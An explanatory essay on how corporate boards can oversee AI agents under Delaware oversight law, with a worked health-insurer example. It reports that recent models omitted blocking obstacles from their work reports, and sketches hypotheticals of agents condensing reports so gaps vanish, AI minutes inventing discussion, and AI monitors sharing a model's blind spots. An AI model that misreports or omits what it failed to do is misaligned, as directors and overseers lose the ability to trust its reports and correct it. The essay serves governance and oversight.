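Explanations are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If the system writes that it denied a claim under clause 14, but the policy has only twelve clauses, the insurer has found a mistake. If clause 14 exists and excludes the loss, the denial may well be correct, and someone can confirm that by reading the policy. But a convincing explanation cannot show that the system would have treated another customer the same way.

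### Logs, and what reports leave out

An activity log records what an AI agent did, such as which files it opened, which messages it sent and which commands failed. It is most reliable when the software around the agent writes it automatically. An account the agent writes of its own work is a report rather than a log. A log can show that the compliance agent never opened the regulator's letter, but if the agent did open it, the log cannot show how the agent interpreted it.

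Comparing logs with reports is one way to catch omissions, which have been a problem in recent models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to the company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in two tests the models failed more often than their predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

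The new models did about as well as the old one on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this among the highlights of OpenAI's safety report. A company could therefore upgrade to a better model and get less complete reports, with no sign of this in the overall test results.

Suppose a manufacturer tells an agent to check 1,200 supplier contracts for signs of bribery. Ninety of the files will not open. The agent checks the other 1,110 and truthfully reports that it found no signs of bribery. A second agent shortens this to "supplier review complete, no issues" for the directors. They cannot tell from that line that ninety contracts went unchecked, and those might be the ones somebody wanted to hide.

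This kind of omission is hard for a board to catch because a director has no reason to ask about ninety files she has never heard of, whereas she can challenge a false statement if she knows it is false. The main problem at Blue Bell and Teligent was also what the directors did not hear. Omissions accumulate as reports pass upwards. If agents at each of three levels independently leave out one obstacle in five, about half of the obstacles will be missing from the report that reaches the board.

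A simple remedy is to require every report to include three numbers: how many items the agent should have checked, how many it did check and how many it could not. The company can then compare those numbers with the log, preferably using ordinary software that only counts. If a report lists 1,200 items due, 1,110 checked and 90 unreadable, the directors can ask why the 90 were unreadable.

### People who check the AI's work

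Many companies promise that a human will review their AI's decisions. The review is a safeguard only if the human sometimes disagrees when the AI is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half got its ordinary advice. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. The doctors with ordinary advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3%.

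The trial was small and used written cases, so it is not a reliable guide to the size of the gap among insurance staff. But the participants were qualified, had recently been trained in the weaknesses of AI, and were free to ignore the advice. A claims reviewer with a hundred files to finish that day may well do worse. Real errors are also likely to be rarer than those in the trial, and a reviewer who has agreed with the system 900 times in a row will probably be less alert to the next error.

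The insurer can reduce this effect by having reviewers decide a sample of claims before they see the AI's answer. That takes longer than glancing at a finished decision, but it produces an opinion the AI has not influenced.

A board can also have the reviewers tested. Suppose the pharmacy secretly adds 50 invalid prescriptions to the pharmacist's pile and she catches 30. She is missing four in ten violations, so the 3,000 opioid prescriptions she found clean support an upper limit on the violation rate of about 0.17% rather than 0.1%. Without such a test, a board told that reviewers agree with the AI 99.8% of the time cannot tell whether the AI is excellent or the reviewers have stopped checking its work.

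### A second AI as checker

Human review is slow and expensive, so companies will often have one AI system check another. A second system can examine all 10,000 of the pharmacy's daily tasks, which no pharmacist could do. Suppose the pharmacy uses two AI checkers, each of which misses 10% of violations, and stops any task that either flags.

Out of 1,000 violations, the first checker misses 100. If the second checker's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it misses 10% of those 100, so ten violations, or 1% of the total, get past both. But if both checkers struggle with the same things, such as poorly handwritten prescriptions, the second might miss 60 of the 100, and the pair would miss 6%. If the second misses every violation the first misses, all 100 get through, and the pair does no better than the first checker alone.

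Different models' mistakes tend to overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, chance alone would produce a match a third of the time.

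Models with the same maker or a similar design shared more of their errors. But the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them on different designs, which is more worrying for a board. Buying the second checker from another vendor is still sensible, but it may help less than the directors expect.

The 60% figure measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often the second is wrong when the first is, so the pharmacy cannot use it to estimate how many violations its own pair of checkers would miss. The pharmacy can measure that by giving both checkers the same 1,000 known violations and counting how many get past both. A board that sees only each checker's separate score cannot tell whether the pair misses 1% of violations or 10%. If the overlap is large, a different type of checker may be more useful than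 another language model. Ordinary software could confirm that every opioid order has a prescription number matching an official record, and it would not have a language model's trouble with handwriting.

A second checker also adds false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of lawful tasks and their errors are independent, the pair will wrongly stop nearly 10%, or almost 1,000 tasks a day. Managers will be tempted to stop a task only when both checkers flag it. That would cut the false alarms to about 25 a day, but the pair would then miss 19% of violations, nearly twice as many as either would miss alone.

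## Records as proof of good faith

A board that tests its AI carefully may have to prove it in court years later. A shareholder who thinks the board did nothing has a harder task, because she must plead specific facts about what the directors knew before she can question them or demand their emails. Most of those facts are in the company's files, so oversight suits usually begin with a request to inspect company records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute.

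### How a shareholder gets records

Section 220, in the copy published by Counsel Stack, sets out the procedure:

1. The shareholder sends the company a written demand under oath. She must act in good faith and for a proper purpose, and describe that purpose and the records she wants "with reasonable particularity".
2. The company has five business days to reply.
3. If it refuses or does not answer, she can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection.

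Investigating wrongdoing is a proper purpose for demanding records, but the shareholder needs a "credible basis" for suspecting it. Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025) lists mere curiosity and fishing expeditions among the improper purposes. In March 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court accepted "sufficiently reliable hearsay" as evidence in a case where a Paramount shareholder had relied partly on news reports, according to A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026). That could help a shareholder whose only evidence is a newspaper interview with an unnamed engineer. But if an AI system fails and nobody outside the company notices, shareholders will have no basis for a demand.

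### What the 2025 amendments cover

For decades Delaware's corporation statute did not define "books and records". In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder of the software company Palantir inspect emails, and such requests became common. Zeberkiewicz and Mammarella (2025) argue in *The DGCL's Newly Enacted Safe Harbor Procedures and Books and Records Regime* that the inspection process had become slow and expensive for companies. Zeberkiewicz helped draft the subsequent amendments, which Delaware's governor signed on 25 March 2025.

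The statute now lists nine categories of records. Two matter most in an oversight case:

- minutes of meetings of the board and its committees, and records of their actions; and
- materials provided to the board or a committee "in connection with actions taken by" it.

The other seven are the charter, the bylaws, minutes of shareholder meetings, communications to shareholders generally, annual financial statements, certain agreements with shareholders, and questionnaires about directors' and officers' independence.

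The word "actions" could give boards that ignore warnings the best excuse for withholding them. In the earlier hypothetical, the head of compliance told the bank's board that its AI missed four in ten suspicious payments, and the directors then moved on to the dividend. The bank could argue that her report is not on the list because the board took no action in connection with it. A judge might well reject that argument by treating the receipt and discussion of a report as an action. The minutes are on the list in any case, and if they mention the report, the shareholder at least knows what to ask for.

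A court can order a company to produce records beyond the list in two situations. If the company has no minutes or annual financial statements, for example, the court can order it to produce their "functional equivalent". For other records, such as emails, the shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary and essential to her purpose. Before 2025 she had to prove her need only on the balance of probabilities, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025). The change may be smaller in practice than it sounds, because courts already treated emails as the exception, according to Morris James' *Scarantino v. The Trade Desk, Inc* (2026).

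In *Moran v. Unation, Inc*, Wright (2025), a magistrate of the Court of Chancery, gave an early interpretation of these terms. The former chief executive of Unation, a company that lists events, wanted records, and Unation did not send a lawyer to defend the case. Wright held that a functional equivalent must convey substantially the same information as the missing document, and that a shareholder has a compelling need when the records are pivotal to her purpose and she cannot get the information elsewhere. Because Unation had refused even its own chief executive basic documents, Wright inferred that some of them probably did not exist. The ruling is a weak precedent because nobody argued the other side, and a company that defends itself may persuade another judge to be stricter.

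### Boeing: the same papers on both sides

Boeing's shareholders obtained board records under section 220 and used them as the basis for their complaint about the door plug accident. The defendants responded with well over a hundred exhibits, many of which were full copies of the same reports. Both sides accepted that Zurn could read the documents to check whether the complaint described them accurately.

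The shareholders alleged, for example, that the board had kept production targets it knew were unsafe. They cited a December 2022 presentation that marked staffing, quality, suppliers and factory health as yellow or red risks to the 737 MAX schedule. But the same presentation showed directors that management had pushed its target dates back by several months. Zurn took this as a sign that the company was adjusting its plans to the risks.

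The 2025 amendments make this kind of reply easier. A company can now refuse to hand over records unless the shareholder agrees that everything in them counts as part of any complaint she files on the subject. This condition prevents her from quoting the warning while leaving out the remedy that the records also show.

The Delaware shareholders also tried to get more than board papers. Boeing had produced millions of pages in related federal litigation in Virginia, and the shareholders asked for copies, pointing out that this would cost the company almost nothing. On 26 June 2025 Zurn put discovery on hold. Speers and Wu (2025), in *Chancery Court Bars Discovery to Support Demand Futility*, give her three reasons:

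1. The shareholders already had records from their section 220 demand, and had in effect admitted that these were enough to file a complaint.
2. Shareholders generally cannot use discovery to show demand futility, because the law presumes that the board can manage the company's claims.
3. The defendants were about to ask her to dismiss the whole case, and none of the usual exceptions applied.

Zurn wrote, "That a rule is easy to break does not justify breaking it." She did not impose an absolute ban, but Speers and Wu expect any exceptions to be narrow. The suit later failed partly because the shareholders could not show that directors knew what certain letters from the aviation regulator were about. The Virginia documents might have shown whether they did.

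### Teligent: a plaintiff who owned the files

When the drug maker Teligent went bankrupt, its administrator took over a shareholder's suit against the directors. He did not need section 220 to get the company's files, because they belonged to the company he represented. Ekiner and Felger (2025), in *Post-Bankruptcy Regulatory Compliance Claims Against Corporate Officers Stand after 'Caremark' Claim Challenge*, call this an "informational advantage" and are not surprised that his oversight claims survived.

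One Teligent executive's email advising another not to tell the board about an FDA inspection shows how large the advantage is. According to Mondaq's *An Updated Primer on Delaware Books and Records Demands*, earlier court decisions called such messages "officer-level materials", meaning communications among officers or employees that nobody passed up to the board. The new list does not include them. A shareholder today would probably see only minutes that never mentioned the inspection. Those might support a claim that the board had no reporting system, but she would struggle to show that an officer had deliberately kept the news from the directors.

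Having every document does not settle a case. In her August 2026 ruling, McCormick wrote that judges should rarely decide questions of motive or intention without a trial. She was reluctant to work through a large paper record without witnesses to explain it.

### Which AI records a shareholder can see

A company that uses AI may have a record of every decision the system has made, but a shareholder will usually see very little of it. The answers below are inferences from the statute's wording.

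| Record | Can a shareholder inspect it? |
|---|---|
| Board minutes drafted by an AI tool | Yes, because the list covers minutes regardless of how they were written |
| AI-written report in the board's papers | Yes, if it relates to an action the board took |
| Live dashboard that directors can open | Unclear, and the figures may have changed since the directors looked |
| AI transcript of a board meeting | Probably only if the company has no minutes, or if she shows a compelling need |
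| Summary that one director made privately with an AI tool | Probably only if she shows a compelling need, and it may not be a company record at all |
| Test results that went only to managers | Only if she shows a compelling need |
| Log of the system's individual decisions | Only if she shows a compelling need |

How the company stores a record should not matter, because minutes, board papers and logs remain what they are whether they are kept in a database or on paper. Section 224, as set out in Counsel Stack's *Delaware Statutes* (2026), allows the company to keep its records in databases as long as it can turn them into legible paper copies within a reasonable time.

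A shareholder who wants logs would have to make a narrow request. The *Unation* ruling requires "rifled precision", according to JD Supra's *Court of Chancery Issues First Decision*. The online pharmacy's agents complete 10,000 tasks a day, so a demand for a year of logs would cover 3.65 million tasks and would almost certainly fail. A demand limited to entries on opioid orders sent without a valid prescription in the month before the pharmacy lost its licence would have a better chance.

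Even those entries might not decide an oversight claim. They would show that the pharmacy broke the law, but the claim depends on what the directors knew. The most useful log may be a routine one from the software that delivers the board's papers. If a director denies having seen a warning in those papers, a record that she had the page open for eleven minutes is strong evidence against her.

Section 220 covers the records of the company and, within limits, of subsidiaries it controls. If the vendor of an AI system keeps the logs and the company has no copy, a court may be unable to order the company to produce them.

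Directors face far fewer obstacles. Under section 220, a director can examine the company's "other corporate records" as well as its books and records, for any purpose reasonably related to her position. If the company objects, it has to prove that her purpose is improper. A pharmacy director can therefore insist on reading the opioid logs, and she would find it hard to argue later that she was refused access.

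### Minutes written by AI

Many companies could save time by having an AI tool listen to board meetings and draft the minutes, but the draft may contain errors that affect a later lawsuit.

Suppose a bank's directors spend forty minutes questioning the head of compliance about payments that screening missed, and order her to report back in June. The minute-taking tool condenses this to "The board received an update on payment screening." The directors acted in good faith, but the minutes omit the best evidence of it. A shareholder who reads them could reasonably allege that the directors heard a warning and did nothing.

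The opposite mistake, recording a discussion that never took place, is more dangerous. If nobody speaks after the report, a tool trained on the minutes of thousands of other meetings may still write that the directors "discussed the matter in detail and asked management to follow up". If the directors approve the draft without reading it closely, the company has a record of oversight that never happened. That record could defeat an honest shareholder's complaint, because she has no easy way to check whether the minutes are accurate. If the suit survives for some other reason, discovery may turn up the recording of the meeting, and the directors will have to explain under oath why they approved a false account.

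The company secretary can prevent both mistakes by checking the draft against her own notes before the directors approve it.

### Summaries that leave out the warning

An AI summary can also change what a shareholder can prove. For example, the AI summary of the insurer's 700 pages of board papers left out a regulator's accusation. If the company sent its directors both the papers and the summary, a shareholder can probably inspect both, quote the accusation and argue that the directors received it.

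If the directors receive only the summary, the full report stays with the managers and off the statutory list. The shareholder sees a line about "routine regulatory correspondence" and has no reason to suspect an accusation, so she cannot show a compelling need for the full report. The omission weakens her red-flag claim because the directors did not get the warning and she cannot find it.

### Logs deleted on schedule

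Logs take up space and often contain customers' private information, so companies delete them after a fixed time. Lawsuits take much longer. The board papers that helped Walmart's shareholders most were about six to eight years old when the shareholders began seeking records. If the case had depended on logs kept for ninety days, the evidence would have been deleted more than five years earlier.

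Routine deletion of records is not bad faith, but it starts to look like bad faith if the directors learn that a system may be breaking the law and then approve a shorter retention schedule. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it generally has to keep the relevant documents, and a judge can hold their destruction against the company.

Deleting logs can also hurt directors who did nothing wrong. If the pharmacy's compliance agent received a regulator's letter and never passed it on, the log might be the only proof that the directors had no chance to see it.

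### Do thin records protect a board?

Directors have some legal incentive to write down as little as possible. A red-flag claim fails unless the warning reached the board, and Boeing's shareholders drew ninety-five pages of allegations from the company's detailed reports. The 2025 amendments strengthen this incentive. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce substitutes, but a company with one-line minutes can argue that the shareholder must show a compelling need for anything more.

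However, judges also draw conclusions from what is missing from the records. They did so from the lack of regular discussion of food safety in Blue Bell's minutes and from the directors' responses that Walmart withheld. If the minutes don't mention a mission-critical risk, a shareholder has nearly enough for an information-systems claim.

Thin records also leave directors unable to show how they responded to problems. Boeing's board won largely because its papers described training, analysis and changes of plan as well as what had gone wrong. A board with three pages of minutes a year might have done the same things but be unable to prove it at the stage when most of these cases end. Speers and Wu advise companies to keep comprehensive and accurate records, because a shareholder who can learn what she needs from formal documents has a weaker case for seeing emails.

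Long but dishonest records would best protect a careless board. They would show safety on every agenda, to defeat an information-systems claim, and describe each problem too vaguely to count as a red flag. AI makes such records easy to produce, since an agent can write two hundred bland pages before every meeting. Directors who sincerely believed those pages would probably escape liability.

Directors or officers who arranged for the pages to be bland would be acting in bad faith, and AI may make them easier to catch. A manager can get a human assistant to play down bad news with a spoken hint, but someone usually has to type an instruction to an AI agent, such as "keep regulatory matters brief and positive", and the system may save it. A shareholder would have trouble getting that instruction under section 220, but if the company later went bankrupt, its administrator could look it up.

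## A worked example of reasonable oversight

Directors have to decide what to do before they can leave a record of an honest effort, and the advice they get often mixes up three standards.

To avoid liability for bad faith, directors must sincerely try to set up a system that reports on the company's central legal risks, and must not knowingly ignore the system's warnings.

A careful director also asks how often the AI makes mistakes, makes sure someone independent has tested it, and follows up on the answers. If she doesn't, she may be careless, but an exculpation clause will usually protect her from damages.

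Consultants, law firms and investors ask the most of boards, including AI training for directors and public disclosure of how the board oversees AI. A board can ignore much of their guidance without being careless, let alone acting in bad faith.

The law firm Akin Gump writes in *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) that under Caremark boards "must take an enterprise-level view of AI risk". This may be good advice, but no Delaware court has required it. In *Marchand*, the judges asked whether Blue Bell's board monitored food safety. Delaware law lets either a committee or the whole board oversee AI, though the Akerman lawyers write in Law360 that if a board has not assigned AI to a committee, there is "no one watching" from a Caremark standpoint. Akin Gump points out, more convincingly, that no regulation sets a minimum for AI oversight that would let directors feel confident they had done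 enough.

What counts as careful may also change. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, suggests that as AI helps directors analyse more information, people will expect more diligence from them. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that if employees use AI agents without approval, a director ought to know about the resulting harm, even if she doesn't. They rely heavily on Australian law, whereas in Delaware a director who merely ought to have known has not acted in bad faith.

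### What boards do about AI

Most boards of US public companies now discuss AI, but few seem to have decided what managers must report about it. In the National Association of Corporate Directors' *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey*, more than 62% of directors said they set aside time for the full board to discuss AI. Of 146 respondents, 36% said their board had adopted a framework for governing AI, 27% that it had added AI to committee charters, 23% that it had audited where the company used AI, and only 6% that it had set metrics for management's reports (NACD, 2025).

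In late 2025, the consulting firm Protiviti and a partner surveyed 772 directors and executives worldwide. AI was a fixed item on only about a quarter of board agendas, according to Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026). The survey is more than a year old, so that share may well be higher now.

The accounting and consulting firm PwC published the most recent large survey, its *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), in September. Of about 600 directors of US public companies, 71% said their boards needed stronger AI skills, and 35% listed overreliance on AI among their main concerns. Only 18% said they received good or excellent information linking AI's results, risks and business performance, according to PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026).

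Directors also use AI themselves. In a 2026 survey of 104 US directors, 82% had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months, and 54% said their company had no guidance on it, according to Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*.

Far fewer companies tell the public how their boards oversee AI. *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), by ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, found that 245 of 3,048 US companies, or 8%, did so. Disclosure is more common at the largest companies. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026) found it in 54% of the S&P 100's proxy statements for 2025, and 28% of the companies also disclosed an AI policy. These figures may understate or overstate actual oversight, since a company can oversee AI without disclosing it or do little of the oversight it discloses.

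Investors want more disclosure than this. In a 2024 survey by Wenger's employer, the voting adviser Glass Lewis, 65% of the US investors thought every company should clearly disclose how its board oversees AI. In December 2025 a committee that advises the Securities and Exchange Commission on investors' interests also recommended disclosure.

Glass Lewis generally won't recommend votes against directors over AI unless poor oversight has materially harmed shareholders, according to its *2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines*. In 2027, it will stop issuing a single policy for all its clients, according to Paul Weiss' *Glass Lewis Releases 2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines*. Shareholders can vote against a director without proving bad faith, so a careless director could lose her seat over a failure for which no court would hold her liable.

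### The insurer's AI systems

This example uses an invented health insurer and invented figures. The company is publicly listed and incorporated in Delaware, and it has ten directors. Its AI agents decide 1,000,000 claims a month, set prices and check their own compliance with the law.

The insurer's board starts by asking managers for a list of the company's AI systems. PwC recommends including AI that the company builds, AI inside products it buys and AI tools that employees use. The board also asks which legal duties each system affects and which executive is responsible for the system.

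| AI system | Legal duties it affects | Executive responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Claims agents | Paying valid claims on time, explaining denials | Chief claims officer |
| Pricing agents | Charging lawful prices without illegal discrimination | Chief actuary |
| Compliance monitor | Finding violations by the claims and pricing agents | Chief compliance officer |
| Customer chatbot from a vendor | Describing cover accurately, protecting health data | Head of customer service |
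| Tool that summarises board papers | Potentially all of them, because it affects what directors learn | Company secretary |

The list also records that the claims agents and the compliance monitor run on the same underlying model, so they may make the same mistakes.

The board assigns the subject to a compliance committee of four independent directors. It writes this responsibility into the committee's charter, as the Akerman lawyers advise in Law360, so that it does not lapse when the members change. The committee meets every quarter and has a fixed list of what managers must report.

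Naming the executives shows whose area each system is in, which matters because officers have their own duty to report violations upwards. The chief compliance officer's bonus does not depend on the cost of claims, and she meets the committee without the chief executive present.

### 10,890 alerts

Suppose 0.1% of the claims agents' decisions are unlawful. The monitor catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of lawful decisions. In a month:

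- 1,000 decisions are unlawful, of which the monitor flags 900 and misses 100;
- 999,000 decisions are lawful, of which the monitor wrongly flags 9,990; and
- the monitor therefore raises 10,890 alerts, of which 900, or about one in twelve, are real.

If each alert takes a person fifteen minutes to check, the insurer needs about twenty full-time reviewers. They will see eleven false alarms for every real violation, and may get into the habit of dismissing alerts. If they wrongly dismiss 10% of the real ones, another 90 unlawful decisions will stand, making 190 in all.

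A reviewer also needs the time and authority to disagree with the AI. Akin Gump explains that under California's rules on automated decisions, a human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it independently and can overrule it. Those rules may not cover every health claim, but the insurer could sensibly apply the same test to all its reviewers.

Managers can reduce false alarms by narrowing the search. Suppose the agents deny 100,000 claims a month, and all 1,000 unlawful decisions are denials. If the monitor checks only denials and is just as accurate on them, it will raise 1,890 alerts, and nearly half will be real. The insurer can check approvals separately for other problems, such as fraud.

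Unlawful decisions are also more common among the agents' denials (1%) than among all the claims they decide (0.1%).

### What the board should see instead

The directors should not read 10,890 alerts, and they would learn very little from the total. If the monitor checks every decision and the number of unlawful ones doubles to 2,000, alerts rise only 8%, to 11,780. If instead the monitor starts catching only half of the original 1,000 unlawful decisions, alerts fall by less than 4%, but missed violations rise from 100 to 500.

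The board needs an estimate of how many decisions are unlawful. To get one, testers run 500 invented unlawful decisions through the monitor. If it flags 450, its catch rate is about 90%. If reviewers confirm 900 real violations that month, the estimate is:

900 ÷ 0.9 = 1,000

About 100 unlawful decisions therefore got past the monitor. This estimate will be too low if reviewers dismiss real violations, or if the invented cases are easier for the monitor to detect than real ones.

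The committee receives one page of figures, with two thresholds for each measure.

| Measure | This month | Tell the committee | Restrict the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated unlawful decisions | 1,000 | Above 1,500 | Above 3,000 |
| Monitor's catch rate | 90% | Below 85% | Below 70% |
| Patients waiting over 30 days for a correction | 60 | Above 100 | Above 500 |
| Appealed denials that outside reviewers overturn | 20% | Above 25% | Above 40% |
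| Pairs of test customers charged different prices for no lawful reason | 0 of 2,000 | Any | More than 10 |

A second page breaks the figures down by type of treatment, such as mental health care.

PwC suggests other measures, such as the share of high-risk systems that pass testing and the share of serious incidents that managers fix on time. These are useful for checking whether managers are following the company's procedures. But an insurer could score 100% on both and still deny thousands of valid claims if its tests were too easy and nobody recognised the denials as an incident.

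The directors have to be careful how they describe the thresholds. If the minutes record that they accepted 1,000 unlawful denials a month because preventing them would cost too much, they will look as if they chose to profit from breaking the law. The thresholds should determine when someone must act urgently. Below them, the insurer still has to correct every violation it finds and keep trying to reduce the number of violations.

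### Tests and complaints that don't depend on the AI

An outside firm tests the claims agents, the pricing agents and the monitor every quarter and after any major update. It reports directly to the committee. To test pricing, it invents pairs of customers who differ only in a characteristic that the law forbids the insurer to consider, and compares the prices they are offered. It also checks random samples of real decisions, though violations that get past the monitor are too rare to show up reliably in a small sample.

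Testers can miss a fault that patients notice immediately, so the insurer has people, not AI, answer a complaints line for patients and doctors. Employees can report concerns in confidence to an outside law firm. The chief lawyer and the committee's chair receive regulators' letters in full, not as summaries.

Each quarter the committee's members also read twenty randomly chosen complaints in the customers' own words. Twenty is too few for reliable estimates, but it may be enough to notice if the official summaries make complaints sound milder than they are. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because many patients will pay the bill themselves rather than argue.

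### Stopping the agents

The Akerman lawyers recommend in Law360 that the board specify in writing which findings a committee must pass on to the full board. They think the threshold should be lower for AI than for other operational risks, because overseeing AI is new and problems can develop quickly.

At the insurer, ordinary software compares the figures with the thresholds, so no AI agent or manager decides whether a result is bad enough to report. If a figure crosses a threshold in the "tell the committee" column, its four members hear about it the same day. If a figure crosses a threshold in the last column, or a regulator accuses the company of breaking the law, all ten directors hear about it within 24 hours.

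The chief compliance officer does not need to ask the chief executive before stopping the agents from denying claims or changing prices. Only the committee can let them start again, after someone outside the team that runs them has confirmed that the fault is gone.

Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible director could not authorise an AI agent unless its authority is limited and revocable. They weigh the burden of these precautions against the harm that an agent can do at scale without human review, so their argument is about carelessness rather than bad faith.

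The power to stop the agents is of little use if the insurer cannot work without them. If a claims handler decides five claims an hour and works 140 hours a month, replacing the agents would take more than 1,400 people, and the insurer could not find them overnight. But if the fault affects only denials, the agents can keep approving claims while people decide the 100,000 a month that the agents would have denied, which takes about 143 people. The insurer keeps 45 trained employees for this and has a contract with an outside firm for another 100.

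If approvals are unreliable too, the insurer can temporarily pay all small claims and have people decide the large ones. For pricing, it can go back to the last price list its actuaries approved. It rehearses a shutdown one day every year.

Temporarily paying claims the company could lawfully deny would cost about $7 million a week, since the month's 99,000 lawful denials average $300 each and total almost $30 million. The directors should know this figure before an emergency, so they don't have to work it out while patients wait for treatment.

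### What the minutes should record

In Law360, the Akerman lawyers give two examples of board minutes. The first records that the technology chief gave an update on AI and that the board took no action, which in their view gives directors no protection. The second, which they consider better, records that directors asked about a backlog of testing in the underwriting system, requested written answers within 30 days and scheduled a follow-up for November.

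Delaware law probably requires only a small part of the insurer's system: the committee, its regular reports on claims and a sincere response to bad news. A careful board would add the catch rate, the test customers and the shutdown rehearsal, mainly because they would help patients and the company.

### A failure nobody detected

No Delaware court has decided a case like any of the three that follow, so the outcomes are inferred from cases about people and ordinary software.

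In March the vendor updates the model, and the claims agents start to misread a new billing code for a cancer drug. Over seven months they unlawfully deny 4,200 claims, or 600 a month. The monitor runs on the same model and misses all of them. The outside firm repeats its tests after the update, but none of its 500 invented cases uses the new code, so the catch rate stays at 90%. The estimate stays at 1,000 unlawful decisions a month, although the true number is 1,600. Outside reviewers overturn 23% of appealed denials, up from 20% but still below the threshold. A state regulator eventually finds the problem and fines the insurer $60 million.

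A shareholder's suit would probably fail on the motion to dismiss. The board had a working reporting system, like Boeing's after it set up a safety committee, and no warning about the drug reached the directors.

The shareholder's best argument is that the directors knew the agents and the monitor shared a model, so they knew the monitor might miss the agents' mistakes. McCormick expects some sign that a reporting system works. But the directors had responded to that weakness by paying for outside tests and setting up complaint channels that did not depend on the model. The tests turned out to be inadequate, but that is not bad faith. The argument would be stronger if the testers had warned the board that they had no test cases for new drugs and the directors had refused to pay for any. Even then, a judge might find only gross negligence.

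### A warning followed by inaction

In this version the testers do find a problem. In May they report that the monitor now catches only 50% of unlawful decisions. About 500 a month are getting past it, mostly denials of mental health treatment that the law requires the insurer to cover. The catch rate is below the 70% threshold, so the report goes to all ten directors. At the next meeting, the chief executive says that fixing the monitor would delay the launch of a new product. The minutes record that the board "noted the report". Nobody restricts the agents or asks for a follow-up. By November another 3,000 patients have lost cover they were entitled to, and the insurer pays a large penalty.

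A red-flag claim would probably survive the motion to dismiss. The warning reached the directors, described violations of law and concerned the same denials that led to the penalty. Their inaction, and the reason the chief executive gave for it, would help a judge infer that they consciously ignored the warning. The company would then probably settle.

Without the rule about telling the whole board, the report might have gone only to the four committee members, and a judge might have disqualified only those four from considering a demand. The shareholder needs at least five of the ten directors disqualified, so the suit could have failed even though the committee had acted in bad faith.

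The directors' strongest reply is that the report was about a faulty safeguard, and no law required the insurer to have an AI monitor. The missed violations were also only 0.05% of all decisions, and in the suit against the directors of UPS, that proportion did not by itself suggest bad faith. The insurer's directors could add that their 70% threshold was company policy, so ignoring it was not illegal.

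Each of these points is fair, but the report described both the faulty safeguard and about 500 unlawful decisions a month, and it explained which patients were affected. The threshold is not law, but it is evidence that the directors understood how serious a 50% catch rate was. They could have kept the agents running for a good reason, such as a faster way to protect patients, as long as they acted on that reason and recorded it.

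### No board-level system

Now suppose the insurer's managers have the same monitor and the same twenty reviewers, but the board has set up no system for checking whether the company handles claims lawfully. No committee is responsible for the issue, and managers have no instructions to report on it. AI is on the agenda of every board meeting, but the presentations cover cost savings, the speed of decisions and competitors' products. The reviewers notice the unlawful mental health denials in January. Managers discuss them for eight months without telling the directors, who learn of them from a newspaper.

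An information-systems claim would probably survive the motion to dismiss. Paying policyholders' valid claims is one of a health insurer's central legal duties, and the board had no system for learning whether the company was doing so. Regular discussion of AI would not help the directors much, just as briefings on operations did not help Blue Bell's directors. A red-flag claim would probably fail, because no warning reached the directors before the newspaper story.

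A company without AI oversight is not necessarily in danger. The 92% of companies in the ISS review that disclosed no board oversight of AI may include many whose boards monitor their central legal duties without mentioning AI.

The directors' best defence would be that they had some kind of system. Suppose the audit committee received a yearly summary of calls to the employees' ethics hotline, and a few of the calls were about claims. The directors would argue that they had not utterly failed to oversee the company, because they received at least a yearly summary. A judge who followed *Marchand* and the Teligent ruling would probably reject this argument at the start of the case, because the summary covered claims only if an employee happened to call about them. If the audit committee had instead received even a superficial yearly report on whether the company was handling claims lawfully,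 the directors would have a good chance of winning.

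## Whether a bad-faith standard is strong enough for companies run by AI

In the first of the insurer's three failures, AI agents unlawfully denied 4,200 claims, and the directors would probably owe nothing because no warning reached them. A critic of Delaware law could generalise from that case:

1. Directors are liable for poor oversight only if they knew they were failing in their duty.
2. AI that does the work, checks it and writes the reports keeps directors from knowing what has gone wrong.
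3. So the more a company automates, the less its directors risk liability.

If this is right, automation will gradually empty the duty of oversight, and a board could protect itself by buying enough software.

### What directors have to know

The argument conflates two kinds of knowledge. A shareholder has to show that directors knew they were neglecting their job, not that they knew the company was breaking the law. Even if AI hid unlawful denials from the insurer's directors, they would still know that they had never asked anyone to report on whether the company pays valid claims. In the version of the example with no board-level system, an information-systems claim would probably survive even though the directors had heard nothing about the denials.

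In *Conceptualizing Caremark*, law professor Roy Shapira (2025) argues that the main purpose of information-systems claims is to combat wilful blindness. Directors have good reason not to learn about decisions that put profit first, since nobody can accuse them of ignoring something they never heard. These claims remove much of that advantage, because a judge can treat the failure to ask as evidence of bad faith. Shapira writes that directors "now increasingly face liability for what they should have known". That goes further than the formal test, which still requires actual knowledge of the neglect. Zurn's 2026 Boeing ruling also weighs against this view.

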